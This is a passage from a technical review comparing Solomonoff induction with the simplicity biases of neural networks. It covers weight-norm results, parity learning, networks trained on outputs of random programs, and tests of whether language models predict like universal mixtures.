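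Jacot's measure of a network sums the sizes of its weights, counting each weight more heavily the more it affects the output. If the total is R, one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by at most ε. What remains can be turned into a small circuit. Jacot also shows how to build a residual network from circuits, but going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit with about a million. The measure also penalises sharp jumps in the output, which small circuits produce easily.

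Even a perfect match would be with circuit size, not Kolmogorov complexity. Jacot expects the smallest circuit to predict about as well as the shortest program unless the program's running time is much greater than its length.

The match is exact for a much smaller class of networks. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. These correspond to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join AND clauses with OR. For example, XOR is "(*x*₁ and not *x*₂) or (*x*₂ and not *x*₁)". Each clause corresponds to a hidden unit, with a weight of 1 for a plain input and −1 for a negated one. The smallest weight norm among the networks that compute a function then corresponds to the length of the function's shortest DNF formula.

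In his thesis, Mingard shows that with random weights, these networks are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias and greatly improves predictions on new data. This is a simplicity bias, but it measures simplicity by formula length in DNF, a very limited language. In a DNF formula for parity, every clause must include every input, because flipping an omitted input would change the parity but not the clause's value. Parity of seven inputs therefore needs 64 clauses of seven terms each, although a very short program can compute it.

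### Finding the smallest norm

Musat and Jacot each prove theorems about the best weights that exist, but neither proves that gradient descent finds them. Jacot hopes to find a similar measure for which gradient descent provably reaches a near-optimal circuit. Musat's paper does not analyse training.

For looped transformers, no algorithm can always find the smallest weight norm that produces a given string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string whose smallest norm exceeds some enormous number. But by Musat's theorem, a string printed by a short program has a small norm, which is a contradiction. Training could still find small norms on particular tasks.

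*On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (2022) gives a positive result about training for one narrow class of functions, DNF formulas in which each input appears at most once. In experiments with a restricted type of network, gradient methods found compact solutions whose units matched the clauses of the formula, although many other weight settings fit the training data perfectly. The paper also proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps cannot converge to solutions that memorise the training examples. Earlier work had shown that this kind of training converges only to points that meet a condition required of any smallest-norm solution, and the memorising solutions do not meet it.

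## Where the two simplicity biases differ

Both priors give high probability only to simple functions. Under Solomonoff's prior, every simple function also has a guaranteed minimum probability, while a network's volume prior may give some of them almost none. For a function *f*, −log₂ P(*f*) measures how much this difference matters to a learner.

### What a small prior probability costs

Suppose a function *f* supplies noiseless labels to a Bayesian learner with prior P. The probability the learner assigns to the labels seen so far is the total prior probability of the functions that fit them. Since *f* always fits, this probability is at least P(*f*), and the learner's total log loss is at most −log₂ P(*f*) bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most −log₂ P(*f*) wrong guesses. Once the learner has seen the label of every possible input, only *f*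 still fits, and the total loss is exactly −log₂ P(*f*) bits.

Under Solomonoff's prior, this ceiling is K(*f*) bits plus a constant. The theorem about volume gives no such ceiling because it gives only an upper bound on P(*f*). Troiani and Murfet's theorem doesn't provide one either, since it uses a network's loss to bound M's and would have to bound the network's loss instead.

Consider a function with K = 20 and P(*f*) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in some network. This is consistent with the upper bound, but the ceilings are about 20 bits for Solomonoff's prior and 100 bits for the network's. (With K this small, the constant could easily be larger than 20.) Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their later paper, give a standard formula that turns such numbers into test error. If a learner picks the most probable function that fits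 *m* random examples, then with 95% confidence its error is at most

[ln(1/P(*f*)) + ln 20] / *m*.

To guarantee an error below 1%, the learner needs about 1,700 examples if P(*f*) = 2⁻²⁰ and about 7,200 if P(*f*) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The gap can be far larger. The preprint also shows that an infinitely wide tanh network loses all its bias as its depth and the spread of its weights grow without limit. Its outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated, so every labelling of *m* inputs has probability 2^(−*m*). If each input is 20 bits long, even a constant function has a ceiling of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, and the learner never does better than chance.

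In an online discussion of the volume results, one critic pointed out that the upper bound would hold even for a network that could represent only constant or linear functions. Showing that networks resemble Solomonoff induction would require a lower bound on the volume of every function of a given complexity.

Some simple functions have a small volume, such as copying a string of bits and recognising palindromes. A fully connected network that learns to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones, because it has no compact way to represent the rule that each output equals the corresponding input. A defender of the results agreed and gave these two examples, but had earlier argued that a function with a small volume must be complex because specifying it takes nearly all the network's parameters. That argument fails because a function that has a long description as a network might have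 a much shorter one as a program.

### The two priors compared

| Property | Solomonoff prior | Volume prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with positive weight | Everything a program can compute or sample | Functions the architecture can compute on inputs of a fixed size |
| Minimum weight of a simple function | 2^(−K(*f*)), up to a constant factor | None in general; it can be zero |
| How weight falls with complexity | It halves with each extra bit of K | The highest probabilities fall roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on the network |
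| Measure of complexity | Length of the shortest program | No single measure; probability correlates with compressed size, formula size, sensitivity and the imbalance between ones and zeros |
| Running time | Makes no difference | The network's size and depth limit it |
| Design choices that matter | The universal machine, which changes K by at most a constant | The architecture, activation function, spread of the weights and coding of the inputs, with no such limit |

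In their paper on low-entropy functions, Mingard and colleagues proved that a network with *l* hidden layers can compute every Boolean function of *n* inputs if each layer has *n* + 2ⁿ⁻¹/*l* + 1 units. For seven inputs and two layers, that is 40 units per layer, the size of the network Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled. For 100 inputs the required size is impractically large, but this matters little because most functions of 100 inputs have no pattern and couldn't be learned anyway. The important difference between the two biases is in how they weight simple functions, and it can remain even when the network gives every simple function positive weight, because some of those weights may be tiny.

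How quickly a function's probability falls as its complexity rises also depends on the network. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias by increasing the spread of the network's weights, but they could not make it much stronger.

Running time matters most for functions that repeat a step many times. A short program can apply a scrambling rule to a 100-bit input a trillion times, and the Solomonoff prior penalizes only the few bits needed to write "a trillion". An ordinary network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each input. Unless there is a much faster way to compute the result, no setting of the weights computes it, so the function takes up zero volume in weight space.

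Changing the universal machine alters the Solomonoff prior by at most a constant factor, but changing a network's design can alter its prior by more. A single threshold unit gives XOR zero probability, and adding a hidden layer makes that probability positive, so no constant factor relates the priors before and after the change.

### Parity in random networks

Parity is a good test because different measures of complexity give different results for it. It has a very short program but maximum sensitivity and a long DNF formula. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* shows that a layered description can be much shorter than a flat one. A flat list for the parity of five inputs has 16 rules, but 8 are enough if some rules can define intermediate concepts, such as the parity of the last two inputs. For 20 inputs, the flat list has 524,288 rules and the layered description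 has 38.

The most direct evidence about random networks comes from the 2023 preprint. The researchers drew 10⁸ random weight settings for a ten-layer tanh network with five binary inputs, using the moderate weights that gave the strongest bias in their other experiments. One function they looked for has the truth table 1001 repeated eight times. It is the negation of a two-input parity, since it outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Its Lempel–Ziv complexity is low, but none of the sampled networks computed it.

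If a function doesn't appear in 10⁸ draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which puts its ceiling at 25 bits or more. A uniform prior over all 2³² functions of five inputs would give a ceiling of 32 bits, so the network's simplicity bias lowers the ceiling by at most seven bits for this very simple function. Trained networks also did not generalise well on it.

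The preprint gives no estimate of P(*f*) for the parity of all five inputs, but the training results suggest that it is low. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs, the network made more errors on the other 16 than random guessing would. A preference for smooth functions would produce such errors, because the nearest neighbours of every unseen input have the opposite parity.

Networks trained on 100 of the 128 labels for seven-input functions learned both parity and the function that compares two inputs. The researchers suggest the larger training set may be part of the reason. Networks can learn parity even if its volume is small, because that volume only has to be large relative to the volumes of other functions that fit all 100 training labels. Most of those functions are parity with some errors added, and they are probably even harder for a network to produce.

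### The prior's share of the blame

Researchers usually study parity on larger inputs in its sparse form, where the label is the parity of *k* out of *n* inputs and the learner isn't told which *k*. There are N = *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) possible sets of *k* inputs. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 5, N is about 75 million, so specifying the right set takes about 26 bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, the description length of any of these parity functions is therefore at most about 26 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program.

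An infinitely wide network does far worse, even with perfect Bayesian inference. With squared-error loss, Bayesian averaging over such a network is a kernel method, which predicts by adding up the similarities between the new input and each training input, with a weight for each. The measure of similarity is fixed before training. We can work out the cost of sparse parity for any such method, with labels coded as +1 and −1:

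1. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. In the space of functions, they are perpendicular.
2. After *m* training examples, the method can produce only weighted sums of *m* fixed functions, one for each training input. These sums form a space of at most *m* dimensions.
3. Such a space can't lie close to many more than *m* perpendicular directions. On average over the N candidates, the mean squared error is at least 1 − *m*/N, and a method that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

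In this case, the method needs at least 38 million examples to halve the average error. The calculation is exact, so this failure comes from the prior, not the search.

A finite network can have a much better prior. Take one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and let every weight and bias take one of eight values with equal probability: 0, 1, 2, −½, −1, −2, −3 or −4. Let *s* be the sum of the five relevant inputs. Five units with different biases can then produce a zigzag in *s* that is positive when *s* is odd and negative when it is even:

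−½ + R(*s*) − 2R(*s* − 1) + 2R(*s* − 2) − 2R(*s* − 3) + 2R(*s* − 4),

where R replaces negative numbers with zero.

The narrow-teacher argument of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that only 1,506 of the network's 102,001 weights and biases need particular values. They take three bits each, so the ceiling is at most 4,518 bits. That is far more than 26 bits, but the learner would need thousands of examples instead of tens of millions.

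The guarantee weakens as the network gets wider, because each extra hidden unit needs an outgoing weight of zero, which adds three bits to the upper bound. The guarantee disappears in the limit of infinite width, which fits the kernel result. The width can therefore determine whether a failure on sparse parity comes from the prior or from the search.

### The search's share of the blame

Nobody can carry out Bayesian inference in the finite network by drawing random weights, since the argument guarantees a success only about once in 2⁴⁵¹⁸ draws. Gradient descent is the practical alternative, but it has trouble with parity for a different reason. With squared-error loss, the target affects the gradient for a given weight only through the average, over inputs, of the label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Since the candidate parities are orthogonal,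 the squares of these averages, summed over all N candidates, can't exceed the mean square of the derivative. For a typical candidate, the average is therefore at most about 1/√N of the derivative's root mean square.

For five inputs out of 100 this is about one part in 8,700. For 50 out of 100 it is about three parts in 10¹⁵, so the gradient is practically the same whichever inputs matter. An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B, so the signal is hard to detect until B is comparable to N.

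The difficulty comes from the learning method, since ordinary linear algebra modulo 2 can identify the relevant inputs from slightly more than 100 noiseless examples in a fraction of a second. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews a more general result that any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages for the hardest parities. In experiments in the same review, standard networks did learn sparse parities in roughly *n*^(O(*k*)) steps, which is feasible when *k* is small. The loss barely changes for most of the training and then drops suddenly, although a useful signal grows in the weights throughout.

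Paren's own experiments used parities of half the inputs, which makes N as large as possible. He trained a transformer on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps, and another with twice the width on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps. The larger transformer did worse. More data can't hurt an ideal Bayesian learner on average, so the most likely cause is the search.

Training accuracy stayed low on the larger datasets, which supports this explanation because it means the transformer hadn't found weights that fit its training data. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the effect weakened but did not disappear. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but this comparison is weak evidence about the architectures themselves because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

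An older comparison also points to the search. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* compares a shallow network modelled on a DNF formula with a deep network built around an exact solution. Both were trained on the full parity of five to nine inputs, with 100 runs for each. The shallow network averaged 95–97% accuracy throughout, while the deep one got steadily worse as the number of inputs grew and had lost about ten percentage points at nine. Both can represent parity, so a good solution existed in each case.

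Splitting the task into steps makes the same function much easier to learn, because the model can learn it one piece at a time. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), a transformer computes the parity of *k* inputs in *k* − 1 steps, each of which takes the parity of only two bits. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs to choose from at the first step, compared with about 10²⁹ sets of 50 inputs, so the gradient has a much stronger signal.

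Noisy inputs cause another failure that is easy to mistake for a bad prior. In *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the training labels were correct but some input bits had flipped. Transformers learned the parity of four of 20 input bits from this data more often than recurrent networks did, although many runs of both failed. On random functions of a few inputs, transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but did badly on clean data. Peters and colleagues attribute this partly to the transformers' preference for functions with low sensitivity.

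Solomonoff's prior would not necessarily avoid this failure. Suppose the target outputs 1 only when four input bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. When the learner sees four ones, the original bits were all ones with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The best guess from noisy data is therefore always 0, and M's predictions would converge to the same probabilities. A learner that then receives clean inputs, without being told that the noise is gone, will get the all-ones case wrong whatever its prior. Parity doesn't have this problem because the best guess from noisy bits is still their parity if each bit flips less than half the time.

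### What would supply the missing lower bound

A network's prior would be nearly universal if it met two conditions. The architecture would have to be able to run any program, and every function would need a volume of at least

P(*f*) ≥ 2^(−K(*f*) − *c*),

with the same constant *c* for all functions. The learner's total loss would then be at most K(*f*) + *c* bits. A weaker bound such as P(*f*) ≥ 2^(−5K(*f*)) would also be useful. It would give a ceiling of 5,000 bits for a function with a 1,000-bit program.

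The narrow-teacher argument gives a lower bound of the right form, but with the size of a small network in place of K. For networks without loops, this size can grow with a program's running time as well as its length. One contributor to another online discussion therefore proposed a more modest comparison, between networks and a prior that favours small circuits. However, the contributor considered it an open problem whether a uniform choice among circuits up to a certain size favours small circuits in the way that a uniform choice among programs of a fixed length favours short ones.

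Looped transformers meet the first condition, but Musat's theorem about weight norms does not show that they meet the second. The theorem guarantees that a short program can be implemented by a network with small weights, but not that such networks take up a large volume of weight space. His negative result about random weights applies to infinitely large networks, and he leaves open what happens if the network's size is also random.

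Choosing the network's size at random gives a lower bound on the probability of *f* if every size has a positive probability. Some finite looped network computes *f*, so *f* also has a positive probability. If that network has W weights, each with Q equally likely values, and its size comes up once in a thousand draws, then −log₂ of the probability of *f* is at most about 10 + W log₂ Q bits.

But W can be much larger than K(*f*). In Musat's construction, the table that stores a program of *n* bits has about *n*²/(log₂ *n*)⁴ entries, most of them zero. If the prior gives all weight values equal probability, each zero takes as many bits as any other entry, and for long programs the ceiling from this construction grows almost as fast as the square of the program's length. A prior that gave zeros a high probability could lower this ceiling considerably, because the table holds only about as much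 information as the program.

One can also choose the prior deliberately. According to Musat, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses transformers' ability to run any program to define a prior that weights sets of parameters by the algorithmic complexity of the functions they compute. This prior has a lower bound by design, so it doesn't show that ordinary random weights have one. The paper also proposes an objective that training could minimise to find transformers of low complexity, but gradient descent may still miss a short program even when the prior gives it plenty of weight.

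## Do trained sequence models approximate Solomonoff induction?

People use the word "prior" for three properties of a neural network. An untrained network has the volume prior over functions. Training adds a bias among the solutions that fit the data, and this bias depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and any penalty on large weights. A trained sequence model, such as a language model, also has an in-context prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to a new sequence while its weights stay fixed. The in-context prior is the one to compare with M, since the trained model and M both predict a sequence one symbol at a time from the preceding symbols.

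The in-context prior can be quite unlike the volume prior. Suppose a network's volume prior strongly favours simple functions, and we train the network only on fair coin tosses. It learns a very simple function, which gives every next bit a probability of 1/2. Its in-context prior then has no preference for simple sequences, so if we show it a hundred zeros, it will probably still give another zero a probability of 1/2.

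The training data largely determine the in-context prior. Suppose a fifth of the training sequences are all ones and the rest are coin tosses. Out of every ten sequences, two are all ones, and on average one of the other eight also begins with 111. Of these three, two always continue with a 1, and the third does so half the time. After 111, the prediction with the lowest average log loss therefore gives another 1 a probability of 5/6. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the prior for "all ones" is 1/5. A network that minimises its log loss on such data learns to predict as the Bayesian mixture does, whether or not it represents the two hypotheses separately.

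### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to M. No computer can calculate M, but sampling from it is easy in principle, by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording the output. A network that predicted these samples as well as possible would have as its in-context prior a version of M rescaled to make up for the missing probability.

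Programs can run forever, so the researchers limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. Their machine ran a variant of Brainf*ck, a programming language with eight instructions. They removed the instruction that reads random input, leaving seven, so the data came from deterministic programs, whereas M also includes programs that sample at random.

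They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. One of the four was the LSTM, a design that retains information for longer. Two others had an extra memory in the form of a stack or a tape. Each architecture came in three sizes, and the largest LSTM had about 478,000 weights and the largest transformer 4.7 million. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Besides the program outputs, the researchers used two other kinds of data for comparison:

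| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markov sources | Markov sources | The largest transformer and LSTM matched the exact Bayesian predictor |
| 15 algorithmic tasks | The same tasks | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | Random programs | Larger networks generally did better |
| Random programs | The algorithmic tasks | Transformers gained most, but only slightly, over random guessing |
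| Random programs | Markov sources | LSTMs gained most over random guessing |

In the Markov sources, the probability of each bit depends on at most the previous 24 bits. An efficient algorithm can compute the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources, so the best possible score is known. The first row is therefore the strongest evidence in the study. Ordinary training can produce a network that predicts like a Bayesian mixture over a very large class of sources, although this class is far smaller than the class of all programs.

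For random programs, the researchers had only a loose upper bound on M's loss. They took the program behind each test sequence, deleted instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, for each one that remained. M's loss on the output of a 20-instruction program is then at most about 56 bits. Every network's average loss was below the upper bound, but M's true loss may be far below it too, so the result does not show how close the networks came to M.

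The test was also easier than it sounds, because only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything without an obvious regular pattern. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how well the networks handle the more complicated programs, and their loss rose with program length.

### Average loss and guaranteed loss

A network can match M almost perfectly on average without having M's guarantee, because the guarantee limits regret on each source separately and training reduces only the average loss. Suppose a source has weight 1/32,768 in M, so that M's regret against it can never exceed 15 bits. Suppose also that a network's average loss on samples from M is only 0.01 bits per sequence higher than M's. If all of this excess comes from that one source, the network's loss averages about 328 bits more than M's on each of the source's sequences.

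Many programs never appear in training. If the seven instructions are equally likely, a particular sequence of ten instructions comes up about once in 282 million draws, more than four times the number of training sequences, though other programs may print the same output. Ebtekar and colleagues note more generally that a model can fit samples from a Solomonoff prior and still behave in any way on inputs outside the sample. If a network trained on such samples does well on unfamiliar sequences, the biases of its architecture and training must be part of the reason.

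Grau-Moya and colleagues trained models on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their losses were often ten times those of the other architectures. LSTMs performed best. The researchers attribute the transformers' deterioration mainly to their positional encodings, which mark where each symbol is in the sequence and took unfamiliar values beyond the trained length.

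Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. The comparison of architectures only partly supports this hypothesis. Transformers did best on algorithmic tasks, but an LSTM with a tenth as many weights matched them on Markov sources, and LSTMs handled longer sequences much better.

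### Programs that the system writes for itself

Since most random programs print something trivial, a network trained on their outputs spends most of its time on sequences it can already predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5% by choosing each instruction based on the previous two, but they had not yet trained networks on the improved data.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and had a second network learn which programs to write. Both networks are transformers and start from random weights. In each round:

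1. The generator writes programs in a language like Brainf*ck, and a machine runs them with access to random input.
2. The learner takes one training step on predicting their output.
3. The generator receives a reward for each program and adjusts its weights to write more programs like those with high rewards.

A program earns a high reward if training on its output would change the learner's weights along the same line as their overall movement since the halfway point of the run so far. The reasoning is that useful lessons build on one another over time, while the effects of noise do not. Rewarding outputs that the learner predicts poorly would favour random bytes, from which it can learn nothing.

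The researchers then measured how well the learner predicted text, images, speech, music and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its loss followed the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is the level that the loss approaches, and A and α are fitted numbers. The exponents α were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. This means that the loss approached its limit at a similar rate, but the losses themselves could still be much higher. The researchers also used losses on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had some influence on the results.

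As a control, they trained a learner on programs from a fixed distribution that, like Solomonoff's, favours short programs. This learner improved much more slowly. In theory, the two sources of programs are fairly similar, because almost any computable distribution over programs yields a universal prior, as in Sterkenburg's result about biased coins. The generator's distribution could be one of these if programs had no length limit. Its prior would then differ from the control's by at most a constant factor. This factor is ignored in the theory, but it could account for much of the difference in the amount of compute needed.

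### What a time limit and a finite context remove

A mixture over programs with a time limit still has bounded regret, but only against programs that finish within the limit. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, a program that printed all 256 symbols had on average fewer than four steps per symbol, including the step that printed it. That is enough for simple loops and counters, but not for testing whether each successive number is prime. M would give a large weight to a short program for the primes, however slowly it ran.

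A transformer also does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, and Musat notes that networks with bounded depth or memory are not universal. Besides looping the layers, one remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This can also make a transformer universal if its memory is unlimited. But the tests in this section read the model's probabilities for the next symbol directly, so the model can't write out any steps first.

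A finite context removes a different part of the guarantee. Suppose a source repeats a block of 5,000 random bits. M's log loss is about 5,000 bits plus a constant on the first copy, and almost nothing after that. For a transformer with a context of 4,096 bits, the matching bit in the previous copy is always outside the context. Unless the transformer has memorised the block in its weights, it continues to lose about one bit for each bit of the sequence.

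Forgetting earlier data makes predictions worse even when the pattern fits in the context. A predictor that estimates a coin's bias from only the last 256 tosses loses about 0.003 bits per toss compared with one that knows the bias. Over a million tosses, it loses about 2,800 bits, while a predictor that uses the whole history loses about 10.

Longer contexts and more computation reduce these losses but do not restore universality, since a computable sequence can defeat any computable predictor.

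### Language models on images, sound and number sequences

Ordinary language models learn mostly from human text, so it is less obvious what in-context prior they should have. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, on unfamiliar kinds of data. They used its predictions to compress the data with arithmetic coding.

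| Data | Compressed size with Chinchilla, as a share of the original | Compressed size with a specialised format |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of photographs | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, while each test used about one gigabyte of data. If the model had to be sent with the files, the total would be far smaller with PNG. The omission matters less for the in-context prior, because M's guarantee also holds only up to a constant, and the model's size does not grow with the data. The experiment shows that a model trained mainly on text can pick up regularities in images and sound from the context alone, but comparing it with PNG and FLAC does not measure how close it comes to M, because both are fast, simple methods that miss many patterns.

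Goldblum and colleagues looked for a preference for simplicity more directly. They used number sequences generated by small formulas and measured complexity by the number of operations in the formula. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave higher probabilities to sequences from simpler formulas, and the probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They also found that GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured binary strings that repeat a short pattern even when its weights were random. That preference must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, because the model was untrained.

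Both experiments gave the results expected of an approximation to M, but much weaker predictors could also produce them. For example, a method that only detects repeated substrings would also favour repetitive strings. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, therefore propose a stricter test, which uses sequences that ordinary compression methods cannot tell apart but whose shortest programs differ in length, and checks whether a model's predictions reflect that difference.

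### The "lossy compressor" objection

Zenil and colleagues argue mainly from the training objective. If the data come from a distribution P, the average log loss of a model Q is the entropy of P, which no model can reduce, plus the relative entropy between P and Q, which is zero only when Q equals P. The best possible model is therefore a copy of P. The formula doesn't involve listing programs or weighting them by length, and more computation only brings Q closer to P.

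The argument is correct, and it refutes the claim that minimising log loss amounts to Solomonoff induction whatever the data. But it doesn't determine what in-context prior a model has, because P may be a mixture over programs. A model that copies P on the data of Grau-Moya and colleagues predicts as a time-limited version of M would. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to do this, but they attribute the weighting of programs in that case to the data, not the objective.

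The word "lossy" in their title adds little to the argument. A language model with arithmetic coding is a lossless compressor, since the receiver can recover every symbol. The model's weights keep only part of the training text, but that is separate from how it predicts a new sequence.

Wan and Mei argued in 2025 that training language models approximates Solomonoff's prior. As Zenil and colleagues describe it, their construction turns a trained model into a family of programs, each of which uses the model to decode a string. The total weight of the programs for a string *x* is a lower bound on M(*x*), and the bound rises as the model's loss on *x* falls. However, every computable predictor gives a lower bound on M in this way, even one that always assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1. The bound shows that M predicts well wherever the model does, and Troiani and Murfet's inequality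 runs in the same direction. To interpret the model's own predictions as Solomonoff's, a later version of the work assumes the point in dispute, that the family's weight is close to M's.

### Tests on language models

In one experiment, Zenil and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on only the first 16 bits of a sequence, then had it predict the next 64. It got 54% of them right, compared with 65% for a predictor that averaged over an explicit list of programs weighted by length. But with so little training data, the transformer had no chance to acquire a useful in-context prior. The experiment does not support a preference for short programs either, because giving equal weight to every program that fitted the data raised that predictor's score to 75%.

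Their test of 26 existing language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, is more relevant. Each model predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a prior weight of 1/10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128, which is more than five bits per digit.

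The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the choice of 1/10. A Solomonoff prior gives the rule some positive weight, but that weight could easily be one in a thousand, which would allow a regret of about 10 bits. The more important question is whether the regret stops growing. The researchers followed several models to 256 digits. For three of them, regret levelled off at between about 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture. For three others, it kept growing, which is evidence against bounded regret, although 256 digits are too few to rule out a very large bound.

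The researchers also listed 177,591 simple programs for generating the digits and tested whether each model's predictions could be a weighted average of the programs' predictions. They rejected this in 80 of 91 tests, mainly because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs produces. M would fail the same test, because it includes every other program too, so these rejections are weak evidence against the models approximating M.

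The results also depend on how the digits are presented. The researchers placed each model on a scale where 0 means that its losses depend on program length as a mixture's would, and 1 means that they resemble those of the simple counting rule. Putting spaces between the digits moved one model from 2.47 to −1.74 on this scale. Larger models scored closer to 0 in one family and further from 0 in another. The researchers conclude that they have not established any effect of size. They also ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model.

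Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that predict the next symbol directly. They exclude newer systems from leading developers, such as Fable and Astra, which in their view also build explicit models of a problem.

### Putting program length into the objective

If log loss alone does not favour short programs, one remedy is to add their length to the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* studies objectives that add the number of bits needed to describe a transformer's weights to its log loss on the data. With a suitable code for the weights, the smallest possible total approaches, up to a constant,

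min over *f* of [K(*f*) + log loss of *f* on the data]

as the limits on the transformer's size increase. The proof builds a transformer that simulates a universal machine. A set of learned inputs holds the program, and the remaining weights act as its interpreter. The number of layers grows with the running time allowed, and the length of the context grows with the memory.

Such an objective changes the bias of training, and affects the in-context prior only through the solution that training finds. The paper tests a version that gradient descent can use, in which weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values. For an algorithmic task, the researchers hand-built a solution that had a short description and worked well on new inputs. The objective favoured this solution, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find one like it.

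## Arguments that treat deep learning as Solomonoff induction

People use Solomonoff's theory to argue that networks generalise because they share its bias, that training is a cheap search over programs, that training favours AI systems with simple goals, and that a universal predictor could fall under the influence of reasoners inside the programs it runs. Each argument relies on some of these properties of the Solomonoff prior:

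- **Dominance:** no computable predictor can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits.
- **Exponential preference for short programs:** each extra bit of program halves the weight.
- **Ability to run any program:** the hypotheses include everything a computer can do.
- **Indifference to running time:** slow programs keep their full weight.

Putnam's argument implies that no computable learner can dominate all computable predictors. A network can still have a weaker version of each property, and the weaker version is enough for some arguments.

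### Networks share Solomonoff's bias

This argument assumes that real data tend to have short descriptions and that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. A learner whose prior favours the true source needs little data to identify it, so networks should generalise well on real data.

Mingard and colleagues cautiously wrote in 2025 that a match between a network's bias and the structure of real data would help explain generalisation. They also saw a qualitative similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since both include every hypothesis in principle and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one bias can work across many domains because datasets from those domains share a kind of structure. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, made the related argument in 2025 that a learner can safely use a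 very flexible class of functions if it has a soft preference for simple ones.

The first premise is about the world, not the prior. The second requires an exponential preference for simplicity only among the functions people want networks to learn, because the upper bound on a Bayesian learner's loss depends only on the target's prior probability. The argument therefore requires something like dominance only if its conclusion is that networks will also do well on every other source with a short program.

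Sterkenburg points out that Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity with Lempel–Ziv compression, so they found that a network's prior resembles the prior corresponding to a popular compressor. He considers this interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat such a prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. Every predictor is biased towards simplicity under some code, and every computable predictor fails on some data. He therefore thinks identifying a network's bias is only a starting point, and the main task is to find out which data that bias suits.

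Parity supports his advice. It has such a short program that networks approximating M would be expected to learn it easily. The experiments found that networks have trouble with it, as their measured preference for low sensitivity would suggest. But his objection does not affect the modest version of the argument. In the seven-bit experiments, the measured prior roughly predicted how trained networks would behave, and this prediction does not depend on any connection with Solomonoff.

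Ebtekar and colleagues want a deeper explanation, because showing that a bias happens to suit current data doesn't explain why anyone should have expected it to. They start from the dilemma that a learner choosing from a small class of functions may find none that fits the data, while a learner choosing from a class large enough to fit any data will predict well only if its preference among the fitting functions suits the problem.

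Past success can't justify a preference for simplicity, because the no-free-lunch counting argument also applies to learning a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point against Goldblum, who appeals to the simplicity of real datasets. They don't dispute that these datasets are simple, but they ask in what language they are simple, and why a learner should expect the next dataset to be simple too.

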